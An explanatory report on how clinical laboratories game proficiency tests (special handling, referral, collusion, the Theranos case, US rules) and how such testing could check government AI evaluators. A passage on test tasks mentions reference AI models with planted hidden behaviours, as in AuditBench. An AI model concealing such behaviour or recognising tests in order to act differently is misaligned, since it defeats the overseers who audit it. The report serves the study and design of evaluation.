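# Teaching to the test and special handling of proficiency samples: lessons from clinical laboratories for testing AI evaluators

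## What proficiency testing is and how it could be applied to AI evaluators

A proficiency test is a check on an examiner. An organiser sends the examiner a sample or task whose answer the organiser already knows, then scores the result the examiner reports. Clinical laboratories, which analyse blood and other samples for doctors, have taken such tests since the 1940s.

The same idea could apply to AI evaluators, the bodies that assess what an AI model can do and how dangerous it is. Several governments now have one, and some of these evaluators look for abilities such as helping to build weapons or break into computer systems. Other governments have little evidence to help them decide whether to trust the findings. A proficiency test would give them some, though it is harder to say how much, and the long record of clinical laboratories is the best place to look for an answer.

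### A test from start to finish

Suppose an organiser wants to know how well laboratories measure cholesterol. It collects blood serum, usually from several donors because one rarely gives enough, mixes it, divides it into identical portions and freezes them. Ideally the portions survive the post, cost little, cover the range of concentrations that doctors see, and behave in the laboratories' instruments as a patient's serum would. Miller, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment*, consider it impossible to meet all these requirements at once, so every organiser compromises on at least one.

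The organiser also needs to know the right answer. One way is to measure the sample with a reference method, a highly specific procedure whose results trace back to an agreed standard. The other is to work it out from the laboratories' own results. The organiser sorts the laboratories into peer groups, typically the users of one manufacturer's instrument and chemicals, removes outliers, and takes each group's mean or median as its target. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, put the minimum for a stable mean at 20 laboratories. They also note that US tests generally rely on peer groups rather than reference methods. With peer-group targets, if one maker's instrument reads 10% high, all its users get results that are 10% high and all of them pass.

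The organiser sets limits around the target. Some organisers accept any result within two or three standard deviations of the group. Regulators tend to set wider limits, because they mainly want to find the laboratories that should not be practising at all.

The testing provider then sends the samples to each laboratory. The laboratory knows that they are test samples but not what they contain, and it should run them the way it runs patients' samples. It reports its results and later receives a sheet showing the target value, its own result and whether that result was acceptable.

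In the United States, federal law makes these tests compulsory, while private and state organisations run them (there were 15 approved providers in 2007). As Peterson and colleagues described the scheme in 2008, a provider had to hold at least three rounds a year for most substances, with five samples in each round. A laboratory passed a round if at least four of its five results fell within the limits, but transfusion medicine required a perfect score. The provider sent the scores to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that can impose sanctions on laboratories that fail. Inspectors often began their assessment by reading the scores from the past year or two.

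Proficiency testing grew out of poor results in a 1946 survey, directed by the pathologist F. William Sunderman, in which Pennsylvania laboratories made some common chemical measurements. Peterson and colleagues report that volunteers from New Jersey and Delaware also took part, that the laboratories tested 12 samples, and that most of the results were unsatisfactory. The College of American Pathologists' *First CAP Chemistry Survey* reports that a national survey of 100 to 200 laboratories was proposed in November 1947, and that a 1949 mailing to 650 laboratories drew about 500 replies.

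Participation in proficiency testing was voluntary until the Medicare provisions of 1965 and the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 required it of certain laboratories. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 extended the requirement to every laboratory that does more than the simplest "waived" tests, of which blood glucose is the most common. By then there were reports of laboratories handling proficiency samples differently from patients' samples, and the new law and its regulations prohibited this.

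### What the score has to predict

A laboratory's score on 15 test samples a year matters because regulators, doctors and patients take it to predict the quality of routine work, the thousands of ordinary samples that no organiser checks. The scheme depends on this assumption, which holds only if the laboratory treats test samples as it treats patients' samples. Even then, the score predicts only the quality of the analysis. It doesn't reflect other errors, such as a nurse labelling a tube with the wrong name or a doctor ordering the wrong test.

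Results can depend on whether the laboratory knows that a sample is a test. In an **open test**, also called single-blind or overt, the examiner knows that the sample is a test but does not know the answer. In a **blind test**, also called double-blind or covert, the organiser disguises the sample as routine work so that the examiner does not know it is a test. The US clinical scheme uses open tests. When researchers have given the same laboratories both kinds, the laboratories have mostly done worse on the blind tests.

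Three things can break the link between score and routine work, and they need different remedies.

- **Special handling** means treating a recognised test sample with more care, effort or help than routine work gets, for instance by giving it to the most experienced analyst. The result is genuine, but patients never get that level of service.
- **Referral** means sending the test sample to another laboratory for analysis, which US law forbids. The score then describes somebody else's work.
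- **Teaching to the test** starts long before the sample arrives. A laboratory works out what the tests are likely to contain and prepares for that, so that its scores rise more than the quality of its routine work.

If a laboratory can't tell a proficiency sample from a patient's, it has no motive to give the sample special handling or to refer it to another laboratory when it wouldn't refer a patient's. Disguising samples does much less to prevent teaching to the test, because a laboratory that has prepared narrowly can handle the test sample exactly like a patient's and still get a score that overstates how well it tests patients' samples.

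A score can also mislead when the laboratory has done nothing wrong, because the test sample may not behave like a patient's sample when measured. A test sample that does is called **commutable**. To check for this, researchers run a set of patients' samples through two measurement procedures and fit a regression to the pairs of results. The regression gives a band in which 95% of further patients' samples should fall, and a commutable test sample falls inside it too.

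This can easily go wrong, for example with thyroid hormone. Some of the hormone in blood is free and the rest is bound to proteins. Filtering the serum, or storing it before freezing, may disturb the balance between the two, and then instruments that agree on patients' blood may disagree on the test sample. According to Miller and colleagues, about half the samples that researchers have examined were not commutable.

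This is the main justification for peer groups, since instruments of the same make should share the same distortion. But peer grading can hide a real error. In 2003 the College of American Pathologists sent out a fresh-frozen serum sample designed to be free of such distortions. It graded the results in the usual way against peers, and again against all participants and the reference method. A laboratory could pass against its peers and fail against the reference method, and only the peer grade counted for accreditation.

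### Testing the evaluator instead of repeating its assessments

Suppose that several countries agree to ban AI models that help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each country's evaluator assesses that country's own models and reports to the other countries that the models comply. The other countries want to know whether to believe these reports.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists replication, reviews of method and holistic reviews as ways for an outsider to confirm a developer's assessment of its own model. These become difficult between rival governments. Replication requires access to the model, which may be secret, and has to be repeated for each new model. A review of methods requires access to the test material, some of which evaluators have good reasons to keep to themselves. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece summarised in UK AISI's *International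 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), argues for maximum transparency but still wants to withhold sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep the tasks from contaminating later tests.

Proficiency testing would let other countries check an AI evaluator without examining the models it assesses. They would send the evaluator tasks with known answers and check whether it gets them right. Clinical regulation works the same way. Instead of re-analysing every patient's blood, regulators rely on occasional evidence that a laboratory can analyse a known sample correctly. For AI, no country would have to hand over a secret model, and one set of test tasks could support trust in many assessments.

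However, such a test measures whether the evaluator *can* find a danger, and a suspicious government may worry more about whether it would report one. A laboratory gains little from giving a patient a wrong result, but an evaluator that answers to the same government as the models' developers might gain a lot from a falsely reassuring one. So the assumption that the score predicts routine work matters more here than it does in medicine.

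### What the institutes do now

The nearest thing to such a test today is a series of joint exercises by a network of government institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that the members confirmed a change of mandate and name after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

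For the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on one test, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, differed by more than 5 percentage points, although all three teams had put eight worked examples into the prompt. The teams then shared their code and logs and reviewed the transcripts together. The differences came from how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how long a response it allowed. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

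Comparing results before reporting them was sensible here because the aim was to learn. In a proficiency test it would be cheating, and the US outlawed the practice for laboratories in 1988. It also removes the information a proficiency test is meant to collect, in this case that one of the three institutes, working alone, had obtained a result about 6 points lower.

The third exercise is the latest on public record. Its results were published in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, ran most of the tests, and left the grading in each language to institutes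 with native speakers. The UK led a strand on cyberattack skills. In that strand, the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same baseline on two models, and then each varied different settings, such as the prompt or the tools.

So the institutes mostly divided the work, which is efficient but leaves few cases where two of them did the same job independently. Seah and colleagues also say that the aim was to understand problems of method and that the results were secondary. The international standard for laboratories, whose definition is reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Proficiency testing*, requires criteria for participants' performance to be set before the comparison starts. The joint exercises are open comparisons without such criteria, and no institute got a score.

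As of December 2026, no proficiency testing scheme for AI evaluators, running or proposed, has turned up in public sources in English or Chinese. When the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in 2026, its new product was a guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises outside evaluators on how to choose, run and debug a benchmark. Anyone who wanted to set up a scheme could start from ISO (2023), which sets general requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests, as a basis for more specific requirements in any field.

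### What a test task could be

Organisers of a scheme for AI evaluators would need a counterpart to the tube of serum. One candidate is a **reference model**, an AI model whose abilities or hidden behaviours the organiser knows and the evaluator has to find. *AuditBench* (2026) already uses similar models, with hidden behaviours or "quirks", to compare techniques for auditing AI. One set of its grading instructions tells the grader to check whether a model mentions its quirk unprompted or suggests that somebody designed the quirk on purpose. The organiser of a proficiency test would want a similar check, because a reference model that reveals its hidden behaviour in this way gives the evaluator the answer.

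Here the organiser knows the right answer because it planted the behaviour in the model. Clinical organisers do the same when they add a weighed amount of a substance to serum. Miller and colleagues report that this works for creatinine, a simple molecule, but that confidence falls as the substance gets more complex. A behaviour planted in a large AI model is a very complex addition. It may be easier or harder to find than a dangerous ability that arose in ordinary training, and either difference would mean the reference model is not commutable.

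The organiser could instead send a set of transcripts, records of what a model did on a task, and ask the evaluator to grade each one as safe or harmful. Grading is a large part of evaluators' routine work, and they increasingly leave it to a second AI model that acts as judge. In the third joint exercise, one such judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. Some disagreements were plain errors by the judges, such as grading as benign a task that told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. A proficiency test would catch an evaluator that relied on these judges. Other cases have no clear answer, such as whether it is harmful to send someone's personal data to their doctor without removing the name. An organiser would have to settle such questions beforehand or leave those transcripts out.

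The last candidate is a fixed capability measurement, in which the evaluator measures what share of a set of hacking puzzles a model can solve. Part of the skill is noticing when the test itself is broken. In the third exercise, the instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of it. A keyword search across failed attempts found signs of a faulty set-up in 13% of one model's and 40% of the other's. An organiser could plant faults like these and see whether the evaluator catches them before reporting that the model lacks the ability.

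This looks like the closest match to a cholesterol reading, but it is probably the hardest to score. In the first joint exercise, the three institutes also ran SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions without an answer. For the same model, the UK got 73.3 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The US team had spent extra time on its prompt and had the model reason step by step. None of the three had made a mistake. A model's score depends on how hard the evaluator works to draw out its ability (known as elicitation), and no reference method gives the true ceiling. The organiser could take the best score anyone has reached and mark down evaluators that fall far short of it, though someone might find a better prompt the next month. Or it could compare each evaluator with the mean of a peer group, as the clinical schemes do. But the network has ten members, half the number that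 Peterson and colleagues thought necessary for a stable mean.

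## How laboratories treat samples they know to be tests

Even if nobody told laboratories which samples were tests, they could hardly miss them.

### What gives a test sample away

Patients' blood arrives in the laboratory's usual tubes, with labels linked to a patient and a doctor. Peterson and colleagues point out that a test sample usually comes in a different container, and its label may look different too. Staff then have to enter it in a computer system built for patient samples, and they often have to flag the entry to stop the system from creating a medical record for a person who doesn't exist. The result goes to the test provider instead of a doctor or clinic. In 2008, technicians in many smaller laboratories might still have had to send it by post, courier or fax.

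Some proficiency samples come freeze-dried, so the analyst has to dissolve them before measuring, a step that patients' blood doesn't need. Many providers use freeze-dried samples for therapeutic drug monitoring, where the laboratory measures how much of a medicine is in a patient's blood.

Laboratories can also recognize test samples by when they arrive. Five come together, typically three times a year, from a provider the laboratory has signed up with. The deadline can be long too, because laboratories with several sites like to have one or two weeks to submit their results. Few doctors would wait that long for a result, and the extra time allows a laboratory to repeat a measurement or make a phone call.

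To disguise a test, an organiser would have to remove all these cues, because any one of them is enough to identify it. Relabelling the tube achieves little if the computer record still carries a flag.

### What some laboratories did with them

Peterson and colleagues list practices reported before the 1988 ban. Analysts measured the test sample repeatedly and reported the mean, but not how far apart the measurements were. Managers gave every test sample to the best-trained and most experienced analyst. Some laboratories compared results with each other before sending them in.

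Peterson and colleagues call these reports anecdotal and don't estimate how many laboratories were involved. In 1988, Cembrowski and Vanderlinde published a survey of such practices in Pennsylvania. *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) concluded that about 60% of laboratories made special efforts on open test samples, mostly with clinically insignificant effects. Special handling therefore seems to have been common even after the ban, but the laboratories that did it were not necessarily all hiding bad work.

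These practices are a problem only when a laboratory reserves them for test samples. A laboratory that measures every patient's sample twice should measure the test sample twice as well.

### What averaging buys

To see how much a laboratory can gain from repeated measurement, suppose that the organiser accepts any result within 10% of the target. The laboratory's method has no consistent bias, but its random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6%.

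A single measurement fails if it misses the target by more than 10%, which is 1.67 standard deviations. This happens 9.6% of the time. Under the four-out-of-five rule, two such misses fail the round. If p is the chance that one sample fails, the chance of failing the round is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

which comes to about 7.5%. Over a year of three rounds, the laboratory has a 21% chance of failing at least one.

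If an analyst measures each test sample several times and reports the mean, random errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

| Measurements averaged | Standard deviation of the reported result | Chance that one sample fails | Chance that the round fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 9.6% | 7.5% (about 1 in 13) |
| 2 | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.3% (about 1 in 300) |
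| 4 | 3.0% | 0.09% | 0.0007% (about 1 in 140,000) |

Measuring each proficiency sample four times nearly eliminates a laboratory's risk of failing. Measuring each one twice removes most of that risk and takes five extra measurements per round.

Patients gain nothing when a laboratory measures a test sample four times and reports the mean. Each patient's sample is still measured once, and nearly one result in ten is still off by more than 10%. Yet the laboratory's scores look exactly like those of a laboratory that measures everything once with a method twice as precise. Because laboratories reported the mean without the spread, organisers could not see the imprecision. Four measurements with a standard deviation of 6% typically span about 12% from lowest to highest, which would have revealed it at once.

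The example overstates the benefit of averaging because it assumes that the four errors are independent. Some errors last all day. If an analyst calibrates the instrument slightly wrong in the morning, for instance, four measurements in a row will all share that error. If half the variance in the example came from such day-long errors, a sample measured four times in one sitting would fail 3.5% of the time instead of 0.09%, which is still much less than the 9.6% for a single measurement.

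Averaging also does not remove a consistent bias, and it can make failure more likely. If an instrument reads 12% high on average, a single measurement fails 63% of the time but the mean of four fails 75% of the time, because less random error remains to bring a result back inside the limit by chance. Repeated measurement therefore mostly protects laboratories with imprecise methods, and test scores remain a better guide to bias than to precision.

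*Summary of Workshop 1* (1995), the record of a discussion at a conference on laboratory practice, describes a New York State project called "Retro-PT". Laboratories analysed samples first, and the state's Wadsworth Center then re-analysed them with reference methods. The biases were fairly small and about the same size as those in the state's proficiency tests. If special handling had been hiding large biases, the two sets of biases should have differed. But the comparison covers only bias, so it can't rule out that laboratories were averaging away their random error.

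Giving the sample to the best analyst has a similar effect to averaging repeated measurements. If the laboratory as a whole has a standard deviation of 6% but its best analyst has one of 4%, the chance that a sample fails on a single measurement drops from 9.6% to 1.2%. This probably matters most where the work depends on judgement, such as identifying blood cells under a microscope, and least where a machine does nearly everything.

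### Comparing answers

A laboratory that compares its result on a proficiency sample with a neighbour's can simply copy the neighbour's result, or it can treat a disagreement as a reason to look for a misplaced decimal point or a bad dilution before reporting to the provider.

This still happens. Eurachem's *Collusion or falsification of results in PT/EQA* (2023), a report from a working group on proficiency testing in all kinds of laboratories, describes several cases from members' experience. Managers of laboratories within one company discussed an internal scheme with each other. Somebody posted "virtual samples" on social media and asked for comments. Two participants submitted remarks so similar that they had very probably spoken to each other. Most members of the group worked for test providers and only one came from a private laboratory, so these cases were mainly observed by the people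 a cheating laboratory would try to deceive.

Collusion is hard to detect, so it is hard to say how common it is. In *Collusion and Falsification in PT*, Whetton (2023) collected opinions that ranged from "extremely rare occurrence" to "we have concerns", and concluded that collusion did not appear prevalent. That conclusion is weak because undetected cases could be common.

The obvious sign of collusion is identical results, but honest laboratories often report the same number by chance. In one scheme that Whetton describes, up to 258 laboratories report on a single substance, which makes about 33,000 pairs to compare. The Eurachem group said of colluding laboratories that "if they do it properly you don't have a chance" of detecting it.

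Organisers can make copying riskier by sending laboratories different versions of the sample. In Whetton's example, the three versions have concentrations of about 0.51, 0.66 and 0.79, and no laboratory knows which one its neighbour has. A laboratory that copies from one that received a different version will report a result that is far off. The concentrations must differ enough for a copied result to fail, and the scheme needs many participants to divide among the versions.

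The Eurachem group blamed collusion on the pressure to pass and thought that the fear of failing came from management. When asked whether economic pressure, such as the risk of losing a licence, made collusion more likely, its members answered "YES YES YES". The mediocre laboratory in the worked example has an obvious reason to play the system, since it would fail a round in about one year out of five. Whetton's slides suggest that laboratories have no reason to do so, because many schemes let them pass with less than a perfect score, and that may be true of good laboratories.

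### Different handling that isn't cheating

Some special handling is unavoidable. An analyst who dissolves a freeze-dried sample and a clerk who flags a computer entry are both following the instructions. Such handling can also lower the score. Peterson and colleagues report that some laboratory staff prefer to avoid freeze-dried material because dissolving it adds opportunities for error that patients' samples don't have. Robert Rej of the New York State Department of Health said at the 1995 workshop that differences in process and material could either raise or lower a laboratory's performance.

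A laboratory may also be unable to do for a test sample what it would do for a patient. *Managing Deviating EQA Results*, a 2020 survey of laboratories that test tumours for biomarkers, asked what they did when an analysis failed. Most said they always asked the doctor for a new sample, but 31.4% would not do the equivalent in a test scheme. Because patients get the better service in such cases, the test score may understate the quality of routine work.

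Analysts also tend to be more careful when somebody is watching. An analyst who recognises a test sample might check the calibration first, read the instructions again and ignore the phone until the measurement is finished. Analysts have good reason to take this care. According to Peterson and colleagues, some directors consider an analyst's test results in the annual performance review, and some commercial laboratories advertise their scores. The analyst hasn't deceived anyone or done anything a regulator would want to discourage, but the patients' samples that follow don't get the same attention.

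The motive for special handling makes little difference to someone who relies on the score, because patients don't get the extra accuracy either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy. Threats of punishment may deter a manager from phoning another laboratory, but they won't make an analyst less careful with a sample that could affect her review, and if anything will make her more careful by raising the stakes.

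### Switching instruments at Theranos

A laboratory can also analyse test samples on a better instrument than the one it uses for patients. Former employees accused Theranos of doing this. Theranos promised a full range of blood tests from a few drops of blood. It had developed its own instrument, the Edison, but also owned conventional machines from makers such as Siemens.

*Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015) draws on former employees and internal emails. In early 2014 Theranos split some of its test samples and ran one part on the Edison and the other on conventional machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. The former employees said Theranos was routinely using the Edison for all four tests on patients' samples.

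One employee asked which results to report. Sunny Balwani, the company's president, replied that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". According to the former employees, he ordered staff to stop using the Edison for test samples and to report only the results from the other machines. In March 2014 an employee, using an alias, described this to New York State's public-health laboratory. An official there answered that the practice would violate state and federal requirements and sounded like "a form of PT cheating". The state received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services.

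Theranos denied any wrongdoing. A company statement called Carreyrou's article "factually and scientifically erroneous" (Groden, 2015, *WSJ report*). The company's general counsel, Heather King, told Carreyrou the Edison results came from experiments on leftover test samples. She said Balwani's instructions followed the company's "alternative assessment procedures", which it had adopted because the Edison had no peer group and the preservatives in test samples could make its results inaccurate. She also said Theranos had been open with regulators about them.

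The technical part of this defence is reasonable. A sample full of preservatives may well not be commutable, and an instrument that only one company uses has no peer group for comparison. Laboratories can also check accuracy in other ways, and US laboratories must verify their results at least twice a year for substances outside the compulsory scheme. But this doesn't justify Theranos reporting results from other machines. If the Edison couldn't handle test samples, then no proficiency test covered it, and a pass on a Siemens machine was no evidence about the results patients were getting from the Edison.

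Federal inspectors visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in autumn 2015. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2016) then told the company that it had failed to meet five major requirements and that the problems in haematology put patients in immediate jeopardy. The agency also criticised how the laboratory followed up its proficiency tests. For example, Theranos had measured troponin, a marker of heart damage, on a Siemens machine and said that no peer data were available. The agency replied that Theranos should have compared its results with those of all participants, and that four of its five results in one 2014 round were unacceptable by that comparison. Theranos appeared to have worked out its own "inappropriate acceptable range" from other groups' averages.

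These are failures to investigate bad results, which is separate from the allegation that Theranos switched instruments. Theranos said the agency had issued no findings on that allegation. This is the company's own account, and the absence of findings wouldn't necessarily clear it. Still, the case for deliberate switching rests on the former employees and the emails.

The evidence against the Edison is much stronger. The agency cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for one version of the instrument before 15 May 2014. That period includes the months when staff were splitting test samples. BioPharma Dive reported that 29% of quality-control checks on the Edison, including some of the prostate-cancer test, gave results outside the company's own limits. As a remedy, Theranos proposed to void patients' results from periods when repeated measurements of its control material had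 a standard deviation above 30% of their mean. An instrument with a standard deviation of 30% would give results outside the 10% limit in the worked example about three times out of four.

According to King, Theranos had never failed a proficiency test. The company eventually withdrew two years of results from its Edison devices. FDAnews reported in *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* that CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and imposed financial penalties.

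## The rules against special handling and referral

One paragraph of US regulations, 42 CFR 493.801(b), bans nearly all of these practices, including hand-picking the analyst, repeating the measurement and phoning a neighbouring laboratory. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces it. The penalties for referral are much heavier than for the other practices, and a laboratory that refers a sample is also much more likely to get caught.

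### What a laboratory has to do

A laboratory must test proficiency samples the same way it tests patients' specimens. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements* (1990), as amended up to August 2026, details this basic rule in seven clauses.

Clause 1 requires the staff who normally perform a test to perform it on the proficiency samples too, alongside the regular patient workload and with the laboratory's routine methods. So a manager can't save the samples for the best analyst or for a quiet afternoon. The analyst and the laboratory's director must both attest that the laboratory tested the samples as part of its routine workload.

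Clause 2 requires a laboratory to test proficiency samples the same number of times as it routinely tests patients' samples, so a laboratory that measures each patient's cholesterol once may measure it only once in a proficiency sample.

A 2022 amendment added clause 3, which requires microbiology laboratories to identify an organism on the test as precisely as they ever do for patients. A laboratory that tells doctors the species of a bacterium can't report only the genus on the test to avoid naming the wrong species. Most of the regulation instead stops laboratories from doing too much for a test sample. The amendment also moved the later clauses down by one, which is why older decisions cite the ban on referral as clause 4.

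Under clause 4, laboratories may not communicate with each other about their results until the reporting deadline has passed. The same rule applies to communication between sites of a single laboratory.

Clause 5 bans referral. A laboratory must not send a test sample, or part of one, to another laboratory for any analysis it is certified to do itself. A laboratory that receives a test sample from another laboratory must notify CMS, whatever the reason for sending it.

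Clause 6 requires the laboratory to document every step from handling the sample to reporting the result, and to keep these records and the signed attestation for two years.

Finally, clause 7 requires proficiency testing only for the laboratory's primary method, the one it mainly uses for patients at the time. CMS's *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services*, written for inspectors before the reforms of 2012 to 2014, gives the example of a laboratory with three ways of measuring cholesterol. Only the primary one goes through the proficiency test, but if the laboratory fails badly enough to lose its certification for cholesterol, it must stop using all three. A laboratory may therefore follow the rules while some of the instruments it uses for patients go untested. Whether Theranos's reporting was proper would depend largely on which machine was primary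 for each substance. It could properly report vitamin D results from a conventional machine if it also used that machine for most patients' vitamin D tests, but the former employees said that patients' samples routinely went through the Edison.

The rule allows special handling that the sample itself requires. Under the guidelines, inspectors should allow for steps such as dissolving freeze-dried material, mixing it for longer or converting units, as long as the laboratory records them.

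### When revocation was automatic

The 1988 law required CMS to revoke a laboratory's certificate for at least a year if the laboratory intentionally referred proficiency samples, and it barred anyone who had owned or operated the laboratory from owning or operating another for two years. For other kinds of special handling, CMS could choose from its ordinary sanctions, which start with a plan of correction.

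Wade Pediatrics' laboratory failed parts of two proficiency tests in 2005, and a CMS investigator suggested training with another certified laboratory and comparing equipment with it. Wade turned to the nearby Muskogee Regional Medical Center. When the next test samples came in February 2006, a technician ran them on the hospital's equipment and then again at Wade. In May, the laboratory again checked its answers against Muskogee's. CMS eventually found out and revoked Wade's certificate for a year.

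Wade challenged the penalty in a federal appeals court, but Gorsuch (2009) upheld it in *Wade Pediatrics v. Department of Health & Human Services*. Wade argued that it never "referred" the samples because it used Muskogee's results only to check its own. Gorsuch replied that handing samples to another laboratory for analysis was enough to count as referral. Wade also said it only wanted to improve its work. Gorsuch was willing to assume this was true, but the technician had still taken the samples to Muskogee on purpose to test them there. He compared Wade to a student who looks over a neighbour's shoulder during an exam to check his answers.

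The last argument was that the government had invited the sharing of test samples. Gorsuch also rejected this, because the investigator had recommended training and comparing equipment but had never suggested sharing test samples before the deadline.

CMS's own guidelines for inspectors gave some support to Wade's reading. They described the ban as covering referral "for purposes of using another laboratory's results as its own", which Wade hadn't done. But the statute was broader than the guidelines, and the court applied the statute.

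Gorsuch also quoted a 1988 House of Representatives report that said laboratories undermine proficiency testing when they run repeated tests, use better-qualified staff or send the sample to another laboratory. Congress therefore objected to all three practices for the same reason, but it made revocation compulsory only for the last.

### The confirmatory-testing trap

Many laboratories perform only the first stage of some analyses. For example, a small laboratory might screen blood for an infection and send every positive sample to a larger laboratory, which confirms the result by a second method. This is good practice, and the small laboratory's written procedures may make the referral automatic.

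A laboratory that normally sends positive screens elsewhere for confirmation faces a conflict when a proficiency sample screens positive. Sending the sample away, as it would a patient's, breaks the ban on referral, but keeping it departs from the laboratory's routine. The same conflict arises with reflex testing, where an abnormal result automatically triggers a further test, and with distributive testing, where two laboratories each supply part of the data for one final result.

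CMS's guidelines said that a laboratory should take a proficiency sample only as far as it takes patients' samples in-house and must not send it on for confirmation. But the guidelines were written for inspectors. The law that laboratories had to follow required them to treat proficiency samples like patients' samples, and the sentence that said so made no exception for referral. A laboratory could lose its certificate if an employee followed the ordinary procedure and sent a proficiency sample on for confirmation.

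Laboratories could also get into trouble through simpler mistakes. In 2012 the laboratory of Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center sent six test samples to the Mayo Clinic and another of the university's laboratories, G2 Intelligence reported. The medical center reported the error itself. Fiegl, writing for the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, blamed an inexperienced employee in an Ohio case that year, evidently this one. Officials sent a notice warning that the laboratory could lose its licence, according to The Dark Report's *Time for Congress to Properly Fix CLIA PT Issue* (2012).

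The penalty would have been disproportionate. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2013) said the laboratories had performed more than nine million tests in the previous year, many of which few other places offered. The two-year ban would also have applied to the university as owner, threatening its other laboratories. In January 2013 the medical center announced a settlement that let it keep its laboratories and their certification. According to G2 Intelligence, it paid $268,000.

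Fiegl wrote that unintentional referrals had been increasing and had cost hospitals and other organisations millions of dollars. The College had lobbied for leniency, so its magazine was not a neutral source, but the Ohio case alone is a decent argument for reform.

### Three categories of penalty

Congress passed the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act, or TEST Act, in December 2012. CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (2013) marks the changes in the text of the law. The Act changed "shall" to "may" in the rule that a laboratory lose its certificate for intentional referral, so the penalty is no longer mandatory. Regulators can now replace the two-year ban on owners and operators with a lesser sanction. The Act also added an exception for referral to the requirement that laboratories treat test samples like patients' samples.

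CMS's *Publication of Final Rule CLIA "TEST ACT" for Proficiency Testing (PT) Referral* (2014) announced that, from 1 July 2014, CMS would use this discretion to apply three categories of sanction, reserving revocation for the worst cases. The regulation defines the categories by what the laboratory did with the other laboratory's results.

| Category | Conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory reports another laboratory's results to the test provider by the closing date, or it commits a repeat referral | Loss of the certificate for at least a year; a ban of at least a year on the owner and operator; possibly a fine |
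| 2 | The laboratory obtains another laboratory's results by the closing date but does not report them | Suspension or limitation of the certificate for less than a year; a fine; a plan of correction with staff training |
| 3 | The laboratory refers a sample but receives no results before the closing date | A fine and a plan of correction with staff training; the laboratory keeps its certificate |

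A repeat referral is a second referral within roughly the last two inspection cycles. In category 1, CMS can exempt an owner's other laboratories from the ban if it finds no evidence that they took part or that patients would be at risk.

CAP Today gives an example of category 3. A laboratory leaves its test samples next to patients' samples that are waiting for a courier, and the courier takes them all. Staff notice the loss, phone the other laboratory and have it destroy the test samples.

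The reform would probably not have helped Wade. Wade's first referral to Muskogee looks like category 2, since the laboratory got outside results and used them as a check. But it made the second referral only three months later, and a repeat referral belongs in category 1 regardless of motive.

A second rule, published ten days after the first, created what Dyer (2014), in *CLIA Update*, called a "one-time, narrow exception". If a laboratory sends away a test sample only for reflex, confirmatory or distributive testing, and its written procedures would have required the same for a patient's sample, CMS treats the referral as improper but not intentional. The laboratory still faces a lesser sanction, such as a fine, but keeps its certificate. The exception doesn't cover a repeat referral.

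The regulation now also directs laboratories to handle the test sample like a patient's up to the point where they would send a patient's sample to a second laboratory, and to stop there. This removes the contradiction, but somebody has to know that the sample is a test. A laboratory that couldn't tell which samples were tests would sooner or later send a positive one away in good faith, so the ban as written depends on tests being open. An equivalent rule for AI evaluators would have to allow for this if any of their test tasks were blind.

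CMS still revokes certificates for referral. After a state investigation in Tennessee in February 2016, CMS revoked a laboratory's certificate, cancelled its Medicare approval and fined it $3,000 for each improper referral, according to a decision by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The basic range of fines for violations that don't put patients in immediate jeopardy is $50 to $3,000, and CMS adjusts both figures every year.

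### Nine laboratories with the same answers

Referral is the easiest violation to prove, because a second laboratory has the sample and must report receiving it. Copying results is harder to prove because no sample is sent, but it can produce a pattern in the reported numbers.

In February 1999, after a complaint, state inspectors visited a laboratory near Detroit owned by a doctor, Mark Hertzberg. In the previous year, it and eight other laboratories in the area had submitted nearly identical results in all three rounds of a proficiency test. Each of the nine employed one of two technicians, who knew each other well. In HHS's *Mark Gary Hertzberg, M.D., P.C. v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2001), an administrative law judge explained why the matches could not be a coincidence.

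All nine laboratories reported exactly the same values for cholesterol and triglycerides. They made the measurements manually, in rooms at different temperatures, with separately calibrated instruments. The test provider's technical director would have expected results to vary by 10–20%. The laboratories could also have passed with different values, since any result from 140 to 233 was acceptable for one triglyceride sample.

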